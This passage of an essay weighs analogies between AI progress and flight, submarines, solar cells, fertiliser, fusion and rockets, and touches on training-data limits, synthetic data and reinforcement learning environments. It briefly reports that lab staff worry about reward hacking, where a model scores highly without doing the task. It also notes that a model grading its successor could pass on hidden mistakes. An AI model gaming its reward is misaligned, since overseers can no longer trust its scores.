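That is about ten times the ratio that gets the most out of a training budget. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they exceeded that ratio fivefold, and by 2025 if they exceeded it a hundredfold.

Running out would slow progress without stopping it at once. The scaling law L = E + B/D^β has a fuller form that includes the number of parameters, N, with two more fitted constants, A and α:

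L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If the amount of text, D, stops growing, developers can still reduce the prediction error, L, by adding parameters, which shrinks the middle term. The last term stays the same, so each increase in parameters helps less than the one before. Epoch AI estimates that adding parameters this way is equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levels off.

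Epoch AI's own forecasts are a reason for caution about any predicted date for running out of training text. In 2022 its researchers counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to exhaust it by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as books and papers do, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models could reread text with little loss, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Estimates of oil reserves grow similarly when someone learns to exploit a poorer deposit.

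Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that data is "the fossil fuel of AI", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet. In the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he adds that the field has reached "peak data" and that there will be no more.

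Web text is like oil in that developers found it already there, written by people over decades for their own reasons. Unlike oil, it isn't used up when a model reads it, and people keep writing, so it is too strong to say there will be "no more" data. The problem is that a model learns less each time it rereads a page, and the supply of new text grows much more slowly than the supply of computing power.

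### What laboratories use besides human text

By 2026 developers had several other sources of training data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it trained Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It is hard to tell how much each contributes. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of Anthropic's public summary of that model's training data, found that the summary names only one dataset and doesn't list the models that produced the synthetic data.

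A model's own writing contains little new information about the world, so synthetic data is most useful when something outside the model can check it. If a model solves a hard problem on 1% of its attempts, 1,000 attempts produce about 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. A reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, picks out the 10 for the next round of training. If the checker also passes 1% of the wrong answers, it lets through about 10 of them, and about half of the new training data is wrong.

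The results so far fit this picture. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. According to Data Stewards, the 2026 edition of Stanford's annual AI Index still found that synthetic data could not fully replace real data in pretraining, though mixing the two could speed up training.

Developers also let models practise in reinforcement learning environments, which are software that gives a model a task, lets it act and scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at leading laboratories and start-ups for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which cites a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute models' major gains in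 the preceding months to the growing computing power that laboratories devote to this kind of training.

A training environment turns computing power into experience, roughly as factories use energy from another source to make synthetic jet fuel. This works wherever a program can both set the task and score it. It is therefore a good answer to the fuel objection in coding and mathematics. In diplomacy, experience comes slowly and treaties take a long time to judge, so models still have to learn mainly from human records, and the objection mostly holds.

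### Runways

A pigeon can land on a ledge, but a fully loaded 747 needs about three kilometres of paved runway, as well as air traffic controllers, mechanics and trained pilots. An airliner's speed is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to reach a farm in the mountains. Language models also do best when somebody has tidied the data, connected the software and found a way to check the answers. A high score under those conditions may be weak evidence of how well they would do messier work.

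One reply is that societies built airports after aeroplanes arrived, because flying was worth it. The Wrights launched their 1903 machine from a wooden rail, and other early pilots used fields and racecourses. In the 1930s airlines crossed oceans in flying boats, partly because few cities had a runway long enough for a large aeroplane. The Second World War left long runways all over the world, and flying boats soon lost most of their business.

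AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, are arguably at the flying-boat stage when they click through websites built for people. Kourabi and Patel describe replicas of websites on which agents can practise. Barber and Denain report that practice environments for mathematics and coding came first, and that office work is now a major area of growth. Models learn to navigate the sales software Salesforce, file reports and edit spreadsheets.

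However, a machine's speed doesn't include the time that preparation takes. Driving 600 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour takes six hours. An aeroplane at 800 kilometres an hour covers the distance in 45 minutes, but if the traveller spends three hours getting to, through and from the airports, the journey takes 3.75 hours. The plane is eight times as fast as the car, but the traveller saves little more than a third of the time. Someone who has to write a careful brief for an AI system and check everything it returns may save a similarly modest share of time.

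People are more likely to rearrange a kind of work if it recurs often. An organisation that spends $1 million on preparation and saves $20 a task breaks even after 50,000 tasks. A large insurer could handle that many claims in weeks. A plumber who works in old houses can't redesign them, and may never see quite the same job twice.

| Work | What people can prepare | What is hard to prepare |
| --- | --- | --- |
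| Software | Automatic tests, practice copies of programs | A test of whether the program is worth having |
| Mathematics | Programs that check proofs | A supply of good questions |
| Office records | Common formats, practice copies of office software | Unwritten rules, false or missing records |
| Warehouse work | Marked floors, standard shelves, areas closed to people | Damaged or oddly shaped goods |
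| Plumbing in old houses | Manuals and photographs | The houses |
| Running a company | Better records, simulated markets | A second try after a bad decision |

Unlike an aircraft, which can't build its own runway, a language model can do some of the preparation it depends on, such as converting old records, writing tests and connecting one program to another. This helps much less when the difficulty is a lack of feedback, as it is in running a company.

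Somebody also has to make sure the checks work. A top concern among Barber and Denain's interviewees was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Preventing it takes many rounds of revision.

### Narrowness

Even with fuel and runways, each aircraft does only a few things. One commenter complained in a 2011 online discussion that engineers had built only "expert flight systems" and no general ones. The discussion was about a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly powerful AI might arrive. The phrase alludes to expert systems, programs that apply rules from a single field such as medical diagnosis. The commenter argued that even if engineers had a perfect artificial dragonfly body, they couldn't make it take over the world of dragonflies by flying better, because they wouldn't know how to make it fly like a dragonfly.

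Another participant answered that planes are faster and better at carrying freight. The commenter replied that a harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its body weight, while a cargo version of the 747 has a maximum take-off weight almost double its empty weight. Those figures do not favour the eagle, since the plane can take off with nearly its own empty weight in cargo and fuel. The commenter had a stronger point about manoeuvrability, because an eagle can seize prey on a steep slope or from under water.

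Engineers have since copied several of the missing skills, though mostly in separate machines. *How ornithopters can perch autonomously on a branch* (Zufferey, Tormo-Barbero and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large flapping robot to perch on a branch by itself, a 700-gram machine with a wingspan of 1.5 metres. It can hold its height only to within 10 to 15 centimetres, but the gripping part of its claw is 5 centimetres across, so a sensor detects the branch during the approach and a motor swings the leg to line up the claw. The claw then snaps shut within 25 milliseconds.

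The robot succeeded on six of nine attempts. It needed a launcher to reach four metres per second and a room with 28 cameras to track its position, and it couldn't take off again. Even this took several years of work on claws. *A Review of Bio-Inspired Perching Mechanisms for Flapping-Wing Robots* describes an earlier pair of claws that could hold a 450-gram robot on a rod but had no motor at the hip to point the legs at a branch.

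An airliner couldn't perch this way however good its claws were. The strength of a claw grows with the square of the machine's length, L, while the energy of the landing grows with mass times speed squared, or L³v². The claw holds only if Lv² stays below a fixed limit. Zufferey and colleagues' claw worked at up to four metres per second. A copy with the wingspan of a 747 would be about 43 times as large, so it would have to land at no more than:

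4 m/s ÷ √43 ≈ 0.6 m/s

A real 747 touches down at about 75 metres per second.

Taking off is a separate skill. In *Flapping-wing robot achieves bird-style self-takeoff by adopting reconfigurable mechanisms*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) report building an 800-gram robot that takes off without a launcher. Its wings sweep forward on the way down and fold on the way up, as many birds' wings do at low speed. It stands on its tail and two carbon-fibre rods, so it cannot grip a branch.

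Agility and onboard power have been shown in separate insect-sized robots. In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) flew a 750-milligram robot with four sets of wings. It reached 197 centimetres per second and accelerated at up to 11.7 metres per second squared, slightly more than the 10 they give for insects' sharp turns. It also turned ten somersaults in 11 seconds and followed its course in a wind of 160 centimetres per second. But it drew its power through a wire and relied on outside cameras and a computer for sensing and steering, so it can fly only in the laboratory, as heise online's *MIT* notes.

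*An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 984-milligram robot that carries its own battery. It stayed up for more than 240 seconds and, in a separate test, climbed above ten metres, where the ceiling and the range of the radio link stopped it. Earlier untethered flapping machines under a gram had collapsed within about a second. The battery and electronics weigh 523 milligrams, over half the total. To save weight, all the wings run on one shared electrical signal, so the robot can control its height but has no obvious way to steer. A dragonfly also carries its own energy, but it can steer and catch prey in flight.

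### Why very small machines flap

Engineers give insect-sized robots flapping wings for a practical reason as well as out of admiration for insects. *Fruit fly scale robots can hover longer with flapping wings* (Hawkes and Lentink, 2016) starts from the point that a spinning wing needs less power than a flapping one for the same lift, at every size from fruit fly to hummingbird. But a spinning wing needs a motor, and electric motors become less efficient as they shrink. A motor's useful output falls as length to the power 3.5, while the heat lost in its windings falls only as length squared, so a tiny motor turns nearly all its energy into heat.

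Hawkes and Lentink fitted a formula to data from real motors. If L is the cube root of the flier's volume, in metres, then:

motor efficiency = L^1.7 ÷ (L^1.7 + 0.001)

Flapping wings can use piezoelectric actuators, which are strips of material that bend under a voltage and stay about 30% efficient at any size. The approximate results below also account for losses in the electronics and moving parts.

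| Size of flier | Wingspan | Motor alone | Whole spinning system | Whole flapping system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | 5 mm | 0.8% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Bumblebee | 30 mm | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Hummingbird | 130 mm | 65% | 44% | 10% |

A robot the size of a fruit fly should hover longer by flapping, and one the size of a hummingbird by spinning. A one-gram machine falls in between, and the formulas favour spinning for it, at about 19% against 10%. In practice, though, the motors on sale have too little power for their weight and too much friction to suit robots under a gram, according to *Design, Characterization, and Liftoff of an Insect-Scale Soft Robotic Dragonfly*.

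Flapping is therefore a good method only for machines that have to be tiny. Sample efficiency may similarly matter most when examples are scarce. Methods closer to the brain's might work better there, even if cruder methods work better wherever examples are plentiful.

The narrowness of each aircraft matters less than the 2011 commenter supposed, because people can own many kinds. Together, airliners, helicopters and small drones do much of what birds do and a lot that birds can't. But a fleet is a poor substitute for one versatile machine when nobody knows in advance which skill a job will need. Combining specialized machines matters less for language models, because a single model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, though with some odd weak spots.

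### Two satires about sceptical birds

*Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, from the webcomic Dresden Codak, is written as an essay by Roger Puffin, a professor at the "Massachusetts Institute of Flying". Birds in Puffin's day have built only gliders. Puffin defines true flight as powered movement through the air with feathers and flapping wings, which rules out bats and insects. To count as a flier, a machine would have to pass the "Tern Test" by convincing an average bird that it was a bird. Puffin doubts anyone could reproduce the feathers, and suspects that even a working copy of a wing would be a hollow doll without the essence of flight.

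The Tern Test makes the same point as Hayes and Ford's imagined test for flight. The satire is an effective reply to anyone who, like Meszar, rules machines out by definition. It also illustrates a common inconsistency, since Puffin calls artificial flight a pipe dream while complaining that weaker fliers have already lost their jobs to gliders.

But the joke depends on the reader knowing that people did go on to build aircraft. If Puffin had scoffed at the idea of a flying machine that could lay eggs and raise chicks, Puffin would have been right, but the essay would have sounded just as pompous.

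Another satire, published online in 2022 and partly written by GPT-3, is about demonstrations. It concedes that planes are fast but objects that no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick does. It dismisses height and speed as arbitrary benchmarks and suggests that pigeons might retrain as supervisors of planes.

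The essay satirizes critics who answer every success by naming something else that machines can't do, whether or not anybody wants it done. The goat example mocks them fairly. But the essay also praises a hummingbird for staying steady in violent gusts, and an engineer who wants a drone to inspect a bridge in bad weather needs the drone to do the same. The satire mixes useful objections, which are about tasks that somebody needs done, with silly ones.

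### Displacement

Birds were right to believe that their jobs were safe from aircraft, a belief that the 2022 satire mocks. Swifts use flight to catch their own food, so they don't compete with airlines for customers. Even messenger pigeons, which did work for people, lost that work mainly to the telegraph, telephone and radio. People are more exposed to AI because most of them earn a living by selling skills that developers want machines to have.

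Horses are a better precedent for that danger. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about three million by 1960, after tractors, cars and lorries took over their work. Unlike horses, people can vote, own shares in the machines and learn new trades, but the fact that birds and planes coexist peacefully is not evidence that people will keep their wages.

People have sometimes killed birds for getting in the way of aircraft. In 2009 a flock of geese disabled an airliner, which came down in the Hudson River, and authorities around New York later killed thousands of birds to protect air traffic. The authorities had nothing against the birds, and some people fear that powerful AI could treat people with similar indifference. The analogy can't settle whether that fear is justified, because people decided to kill the birds, and aircraft have no goals of their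 own.

### Machines that help to build their successors

Aircraft play almost no part in designing better aircraft, apart from providing test results and earning money. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them and do a growing share of the research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028.

The pace of progress in aviation is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will improve. Steam power contributed more to its own development than aircraft did, since early engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, but it still took generations to develop. Some parts of research may also not speed up, just as a faster plane doesn't shorten the hours spent at the airport. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the remaining 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. Large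 experiments that occupy computers for months would probably be in that 10%, unless AI also found ways to make them smaller.

AI research is unusually easy to set up for machines to work on, because it takes place in software and prediction error gives each experiment a score. A data-hungry model might therefore help researchers find a way for the next model to learn from less data, whereas an aeroplane can't redesign itself to burn less fuel. The main doubt is how quickly such a model could learn to judge which lines of research are worth pursuing, because it needs many examples and the field has had few great ideas.

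An error in one aeroplane reaches the next design only if an engineer repeats it, and test flights give people a chance to catch it. But an AI model that writes the practice tasks for its successor, or grades the answers, can pass on its mistakes through the training data, where they are much harder to see.

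## Other precedents: submarines, solar cells, fertiliser, fusion and Moon rockets

Kokotajlo left open whether the aeroplane was typical of attempts to build something that nature already had. Submarines, solar cells, fertiliser plants and fusion reactors all have natural counterparts. Moon rockets have none, but a roboticist who accepts the comparison between AI and flight, and still expects human-level machines to take a very long time, uses them as an example.

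### Submarines and fish

The submarine comparison entered debates about AI through the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in his lecture *The threats to computing science* (Dijkstra, 1984) that the question of whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". People often quote this as similar to the birds-and-planes analogy, because a submarine moves through water whether or not we call that swimming.

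Dijkstra's own complaint was that the founders of computing had confused a young field about its subject, and he listed Turing's question as one source of the confusion. He was just as rude about John von Neumann's comparisons between computers and brains. Elsewhere in the lecture he mocked the "dogma" that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper, and he doubted that brute force would rescue the software industry. These views fit poorly with the expectation that machines will overtake people through sheer computing power. He returned to the submarine in a later essay, and van Tuyl (2012) announced its English translation in *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*.

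His remark is about words, so it can't show how well submarines perform. A large tuna cruises at perhaps 5 to 10 kilometres an hour and can sprint several times faster. John Holland's submarine of 1897 managed about 10 kilometres an hour under water, but its batteries ran down after a few hours. In 1955 the American submarine Nautilus covered about 2,200 kilometres under water in less than 90 hours, an average of roughly 25 kilometres an hour.

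The main obstacle to fast submarines was producing power without air. Fish get oxygen from the water through their gills, but earlier submarines had to surface for air, draw it through a pipe or run on batteries. Nautilus had a nuclear reactor, which needs no oxygen. It would have been easy for a forecaster to track the wrong variable, such as engine power for a given weight. The Wrights' petrol engine had matched bird muscle on that measure by 1903, so the forecaster might have expected fast submarines within a few years, overlooking the engine's need for air.

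Nautilus doesn't seem to have paid for its speed with wasted energy either. It weighed about 4,100 tonnes submerged, and its engines delivered about 10 megawatts at some 11.8 metres per second:

10,000,000 W ÷ (4,100,000 kg × 11.8 m/s) ≈ 0.2 joules per kilogram per metre

If a fifth of the reactor's heat became useful work, the total was about 1 joule. A one-kilogram salmon uses roughly 2. Large swimmers need less energy per kilogram than small ones, so the submarine's size gives it an advantage in this comparison, as the 747's does. Still, the submarine is a poor example of a machine that won despite being wasteful. Fish are still better at turning sharply, hiding in a reef and finding their own food.

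### Solar cells and leaves

The comparison between solar cells and leaves comes from people trying to forecast AI. AI Impacts includes extracting energy from sunlight in its list of problems to study. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked through some figures for the comparison in a short document that Cotra's 2020 report drew on.

Ordinary solar panels turn more than 20% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, while crops in a field usually store only 1 or 2% of it. Even in theory, wheat and rice could store at most about 4.6%, and maize about 6%. Photosynthesis can use only about half the energy in sunlight, since most of the rest is infrared, and plants lose much of what they absorb while making sugar and staying alive.

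Electricity isn't sugar, so the fair comparison includes the cost of storing it. Christiano put the efficiency of turning electricity into chemical fuel at about 40%:

20% × 40% = 8%

Solar panels still convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do. Charles Fritts built a solar cell from selenium in 1883, but it converted only about 1% of sunlight, and selenium cells were hardly better 70 years later. In 1954 Bell Laboratories announced a silicon cell that reached 6%. The laboratory had learned to purify silicon and add traces of other elements to it while working on transistors. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the record of selenium cells. Engineers replaced chlorophyll with a better material, and no steadily growing resource had reached nature's level beforehand.

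Solar cells get more out of each unit of sunlight than plants do, so they aren't evidence that inefficient machines can succeed. The equivalent in AI would be a model that learned more from each word than a child does, and nobody would need an analogy to argue that such a model could surpass people.

Solar panels look much worse if the comparison includes the energy needed to make them. Christiano took a price of $1 per watt and converted all of it into energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour:

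$1 ÷ $0.05 per kWh = 20 kWh for each watt of panel

20 kWh ÷ 1 W = 20,000 hours of full sun, or 4,000 days at five hours a day

He thought the fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so the panel takes about 8,000 times as long to repay its cost. This overstates the gap, because most of the panel's price covers things other than energy. Studies of manufacturing suggest that a modern panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, which would make the factor closer to 700.

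Buyers put up with this because a panel lasts for 25 years or more. Solar panels are therefore the closest of these precedents to inefficient learning, since training also uses a large amount of resources once, and everything the model does afterwards benefits from it. The panels' handicap is much smaller than the 200,000-fold gap in words, though. Panel makers can also buy more electricity when they need it, whereas AI developers may not find more text so easily.

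### Fertiliser and bacteria

The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, isn't a standard example in debates about AI. It serves here only as a check on the standard examples.

Plants need nitrogen, but they can't use the nitrogen in air because its atoms come in tightly bound pairs. Certain bacteria, many of them living in the roots of beans and clover, split the pairs with an enzyme at ordinary temperature and pressure. A Haber-Bosch plant combines nitrogen with hydrogen over an iron catalyst at 400 to 500 °C and roughly 100 to 250 times atmospheric pressure:

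N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The heat makes the reaction fast enough to be useful, but it also makes ammonia break down. At 450 °C and atmospheric pressure, the mixture settles at about 0.2% ammonia. Higher pressure favours ammonia because the reaction turns four molecules into two, which take up less room. At 200 atmospheres, the share rises above 20%. Engineers made up for a crude catalyst by using heat and high pressure, which they contained with thick steel.

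This sounds like a win for brute force over an elegant natural method. But the elegant method uses more energy. To make two molecules of ammonia, the enzyme consumes at least 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and eight electrons. A molecule of glucose can provide either about 30 ATP or 24 electrons, so the bacterium needs:

16/30 + 8/24 ≈ 0.87 molecules of glucose

A mole of glucose releases about 2,800 kilojoules when burned, and two moles of ammonia weigh 34 grams:

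0.87 × 2,800 kJ ÷ 34 g ≈ 71 kJ per gram, or 71 gigajoules per tonne

A bean root actually uses more energy than that, perhaps 200 gigajoules, because the bean also has to build and maintain the nodules where the bacteria live. A good modern ammonia plant needs about 30 gigajoules, including the natural gas that supplies its hydrogen. The first ammonia plants, which ran on coke, needed around 100. Like the solar panel, the modern ammonia plant outperforms nature partly because it is more efficient.

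The Haber-Bosch process came quickly once chemists took the problem seriously. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless somebody learned to fix nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber began his experiments in 1904 and showed a working apparatus in 1909. BASF's chemists then tested thousands of substances in search of a cheap catalyst, and the company opened a factory in 1913. Norwegian engineers had meanwhile imitated lightning, the other natural way of fixing nitrogen, by blowing air through an electric arc. Their method worked, but it used so much electricity that it was economical only near cheap hydropower, and Haber-Bosch replaced it.

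So fertiliser supports the possibility claim and is an example of fast progress. It doesn't support the idea that we should expect a breakthrough when a resource passes nature's level, because bacteria don't use high pressure, so engineers had no natural level to match.

### Fusion reactors and stars

Fusion is an obvious difficulty for the analogy. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay rewrote its dialogue to be about fusion. In this version, Longs objects that only stars are known to sustain fusion. Shorty replies that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas, and that if the gas escapes, engineers just need stronger magnets. Decades of research have made that claim look optimistic.

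In the online discussion *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, one participant argued that a fusion reactor is still at least 15 years away, even though people understand in detail what it needs. Nobody understands intelligence that well, the participant reasoned, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) should take longer. Others replied that experts disagree about whether a tokamak, the standard doughnut-shaped reactor, will ever produce practical energy. If those replies are right, fusion is less well understood than the first participant claimed.

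Fusion researchers surpassed the temperature of the Sun's core, about 15 million °C, in 1978, when a machine at Princeton heated gas to about 60 million °C. This didn't lead to a power station, because a reactor can't copy the Sun's gravity, which holds an enormously dense gas together, or its size, which keeps the heat in for many thousands of years.

A reactor has to make do with thin gas that cools in seconds, so it needs a higher temperature. Physicists combine the requirements in the triple product of density, temperature and the time the gas holds its heat:

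n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

A typical tokamak design has 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre at 15 keV, or about 170 million °C. It would have to hold its heat for about two seconds:

3 × 10²¹ ÷ (10²⁰ × 15) = 2 seconds

A fusion reactor that only matched the Sun's power per cubic metre would be too big to be useful. The Sun's core produces about 280 watts per cubic metre, so a reactor producing a gigawatt of heat at that rate would fill 3.6 million cubic metres. ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France, should produce 500 megawatts in about 840 cubic metres, which is some 2,000 times as much power per cubic metre as the Sun's core.

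Fusion experiments have made a lot of progress. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, the best triple product in tokamaks rose about ten-thousandfold. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, first got more energy out of the pellet than the lasers delivered. By April 2025 it had produced 8.6 megajoules from a shot that used 2.08 megajoules of laser light. However, the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the pellet released less than 3% as much energy as the lasers drew. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a hot gas for 22 minutes, though without the fuel mixture or the temperature a power station would need. ITER is scheduled to begin experiments with that fuel mixture in 2039, and no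 fusion reactor has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

A defender of Shorty can fairly say that the forecast hasn't failed yet, because tokamaks haven't reached the required triple product. But that threshold comes from an equation, not from nature, where Shorty's method looks for it. The Sun's temperature was a misleading substitute. For AI, people have estimates of the brain's computing power, which correspond to the Sun's temperature, but nothing that corresponds to the triple product.

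Fusion doesn't weaken the possibility claim. The United States set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952, so people have known for over 70 years that they can release fusion energy on Earth. They still can't release it slowly, safely and cheaply.

### Brooks puts human-level intelligence on the Moon

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has long been sceptical of AI forecasts, thinks that better versions of today's methods won't produce human-level intelligence. His essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, from about 2020, compares AI research after 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders. In his analogy, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) then did for AI what a light engine did for flight. He expects the results to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no winged aircraft can reach, and says that getting there will take something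 built on different principles, as rockets are.

Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them, so the Moon analogy illustrates his view but isn't independent evidence for it. It does show that a technology can keep improving for a century without reaching a particular goal, a real possibility that the bird analogy hides.

His best point concerns what he calls the depth of the gravity well. Two hundred years ago nobody could have said whether chemical rockets would be strong enough to reach the Moon. On a planet of twice the Earth's diameter and the same density, he writes, they probably wouldn't get people into orbit. The rocket equation gives the ratio of a rocket's take-off mass to the mass that arrives:

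mass ratio = e^(speed needed ÷ exhaust speed)

A rocket needs about 9.4 kilometres per second to reach orbit from the Earth, including losses on the way up, and a good chemical rocket's exhaust leaves at about 4 kilometres per second. The speed needed is roughly proportional to a planet's diameter.

| Planet's diameter | Speed needed | Take-off mass per tonne that arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth's | 9.4 km/s | about 10 tonnes |
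| Twice Earth's | 18.8 km/s | about 110 tonnes |
| Four times Earth's | 37.6 km/s | about 12,000 tonnes |

The tonne that arrives includes empty tanks and engines, so the payload is smaller still. The Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon weighed about 2,900 tonnes and sent about 45 tonnes towards it, a ratio of about 65. A very determined space programme might therefore just manage to leave a planet of twice Earth's diameter, but almost certainly not one of four times the diameter.

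This suggests that a better question about any plan to overcome inefficiency with more of some resource is how fast the amount needed grows. An aeroplane that weighs twice as much needs about twice the power at the same speed. A rocket's mass grows tenfold for every extra 9 kilometres per second. One well-known fit of the scaling law for language models puts β, the exponent on the amount of data, near 0.3. Halving the error that data can remove then takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten times as much data, and halving it again takes about a hundred times the original amount. That growth looks more like the rocket's than the aeroplane's. It is less discouraging than it sounds, because nobody knows how many halvings a given skill requires.

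Brooks's timing is harder to defend. The first Moon landing came 66 years after the Wrights' first flight and 43 years after Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket. If deep learning around 2010 corresponds to the Wright Flyer, the same 66-year interval would bring human-level AI in about 2076. That is late, but well within the century in which Brooks expects improvements to current methods to fall short. He can answer that human-level AI might be harder to reach than the Moon was, but then we can't use the history of rockets to estimate the date.

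A reader who commented on the essay objected instead that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while there are plenty of useful machines between today's AI and a human mind. The reader suggested the synthesis of organic molecules as a better comparison. People once thought it required a vital force, but chemists went on to make increasingly complicated molecules without any single great leap. This history fits Armer's picture of intelligence as a space with many dimensions, whereas Brooks's picture requires the human abilities to sit together in one distant place.

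*Biological Anchors* contains a joke that works against Shorty from the same direction. Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon. The scientist takes a ship of 200 metres in 1858, a doubling time of 18 years and a deliberately rough figure of 350 kilometres for the Moon's diameter:

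350,000 m ÷ 200 m = 1,750, or about 10.8 doublings

1858 + 10.8 × 18 ≈ 2052

That is also the middle date in Cotra's report, and Alexander says he fudged the numbers to match it. The scientist's forecast uses a natural benchmark and a clean trend, but the wrong key variable. Computing power is a better choice than ship size because adding more of it has repeatedly made AI programs work better, but a neat trend line is not evidence that it is the better choice.

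### Christiano's comparison of nature and engineering

Cotra needed to know how much worse than a brain an artificial network might be. In his document, Christiano tried to estimate this from other technologies by comparing how much energy or mass a machine and its natural counterpart need to do the same job. He concluded that machines are typically 100 to 1,000 times worse, with a further gap of 100 to 10,000 times in the cost of making them.

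| Machine | Compared with nature | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialysis machine | 1,000 times worse | Energy |
| Artificial heart | 10 to 100 times worse | Energy |
| Solar panel | 10 times better | Share of sunlight captured |
| Solar panel | 10,000 times worse | Time to repay its cost |
| Fuel made from electricity | 100 times worse | Time to repay its cost |
| V100, a 2017 AI chip | 10 to 100 times worse | Calculations per watt |
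| V100, a 2017 AI chip | 10,000 times worse | Energy to manufacture |
| Camera sensor | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse | Overall performance for its power |
| Robot movement | 100 times worse | Energy |

Christiano was surprised by how small and consistent the gaps were, but they look less consistent when his calculations are checked. For dialysis, he divided the machine's average power of about 170 watts by 0.5 watts for the kidneys, which he guessed from their share of body weight. But kidneys are among the organs that use the most energy, at around 6 or 7 watts, so the machine is about 25 times worse than the kidneys, not 1,000 times. His calculation for stored fuel gives a gap of about 1,700, but he lists it as 100, perhaps because he thought the comparison was unfair to engineers. Christiano himself called his sample unrepresentative.

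The gaps also change over time. Christiano estimated that an ordinary computer processor from 2000 did roughly 10,000 times fewer calculations per watt than the V100. He reduced that figure to 1,000 to make the comparison fairer, but even that is a large improvement in under 20 years. A typical gap therefore describes a particular year, and someone who drew up the same table in 1980 would have found much larger gaps.

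His table still affected the forecast. *Biological Anchors* reports that Cotra's team assumed AI would be a tenth as efficient as the brain when estimating how much computation a finished model would need. The comparison also counted against her most optimistic guide, which was based on a single human lifetime. Epoch AI's summary of the report says that Cotra gave this guide only 5% of the weight, and gives the poor efficiency of engineered things as one reason its figure seemed too low.

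In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one of her defenders described the written support for a roughly constant gap across fields as very small and fragile. He also sketched a theory that might explain such a gap. Evolution and engineers both search for good designs, and if both are still far from the best possible ones, the gap between them might depend mainly on how much each has searched.

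Solar panels and fertiliser don't fit that theory easily. Engineers beat evolution on efficiency in both, but they do much worse on the cost of making a solar panel, even though the same people were searching for solutions. A simpler explanation is that evolution had constraints that engineers could ignore. A leaf has to grow from a seed and repair itself, and a bacterium can't build a steel pressure vessel.

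*Biological Anchors* recounts Yudkowsky's objection to the whole method. He points out that nobody predicts human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. That would be silly, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more respectable only because we don't know what the differences are. This is a strong objection to treating any one natural quantity as a threshold. It is weaker against using many cases to roughly estimate the odds, provided somebody picks the cases fairly.

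### How famous successes bias the sample

Even the waiting times in these cases depend on choices that somebody makes afterwards.

| Case | Where the clock could start | Level reached | Years | What replaced nature's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submarines | Cornelis Drebbel's rowed boat, 1620, or Holland's boat, 1897 | Long, fast voyages under water, 1955 | 335 or 58 | A reactor that needs no air |
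| Solar cells | Fritts's cell, 1883, or Bell's work on silicon, 1953 | A leaf's efficiency, 1954 | 71 or 1 | Purified silicon |
| Fertiliser | Crookes's warning, 1898, or Haber's experiments, 1904 | Ammonia in bulk, 1913 | 15 or 9 | Heat, pressure and an iron catalyst |
| Fusion | Early magnetic machines, 1951 | The Sun's core temperature, 1978 | 27 | Magnets in place of gravity |
| Fusion | Early magnetic machines, 1951 | Useful power, not yet | 75 so far | Magnets or lasers in place of gravity |

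Flight has the same problem. It took 104 years counting from Cayley's silver disc and four counting from the Wrights' kite. Someone who wants to show that progress is fast can count from the start of the successful project in each case, which guarantees a short wait.

The choice of cases matters even more. Suppose that engineers pass some natural benchmark in 100 fields, and that a working machine follows within ten years in 25 of them. Suppose also that people remember nine successes out of ten but only one failure out of ten:

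25 successes × 0.9 = 22.5 remembered

75 failures × 0.1 = 7.5 remembered

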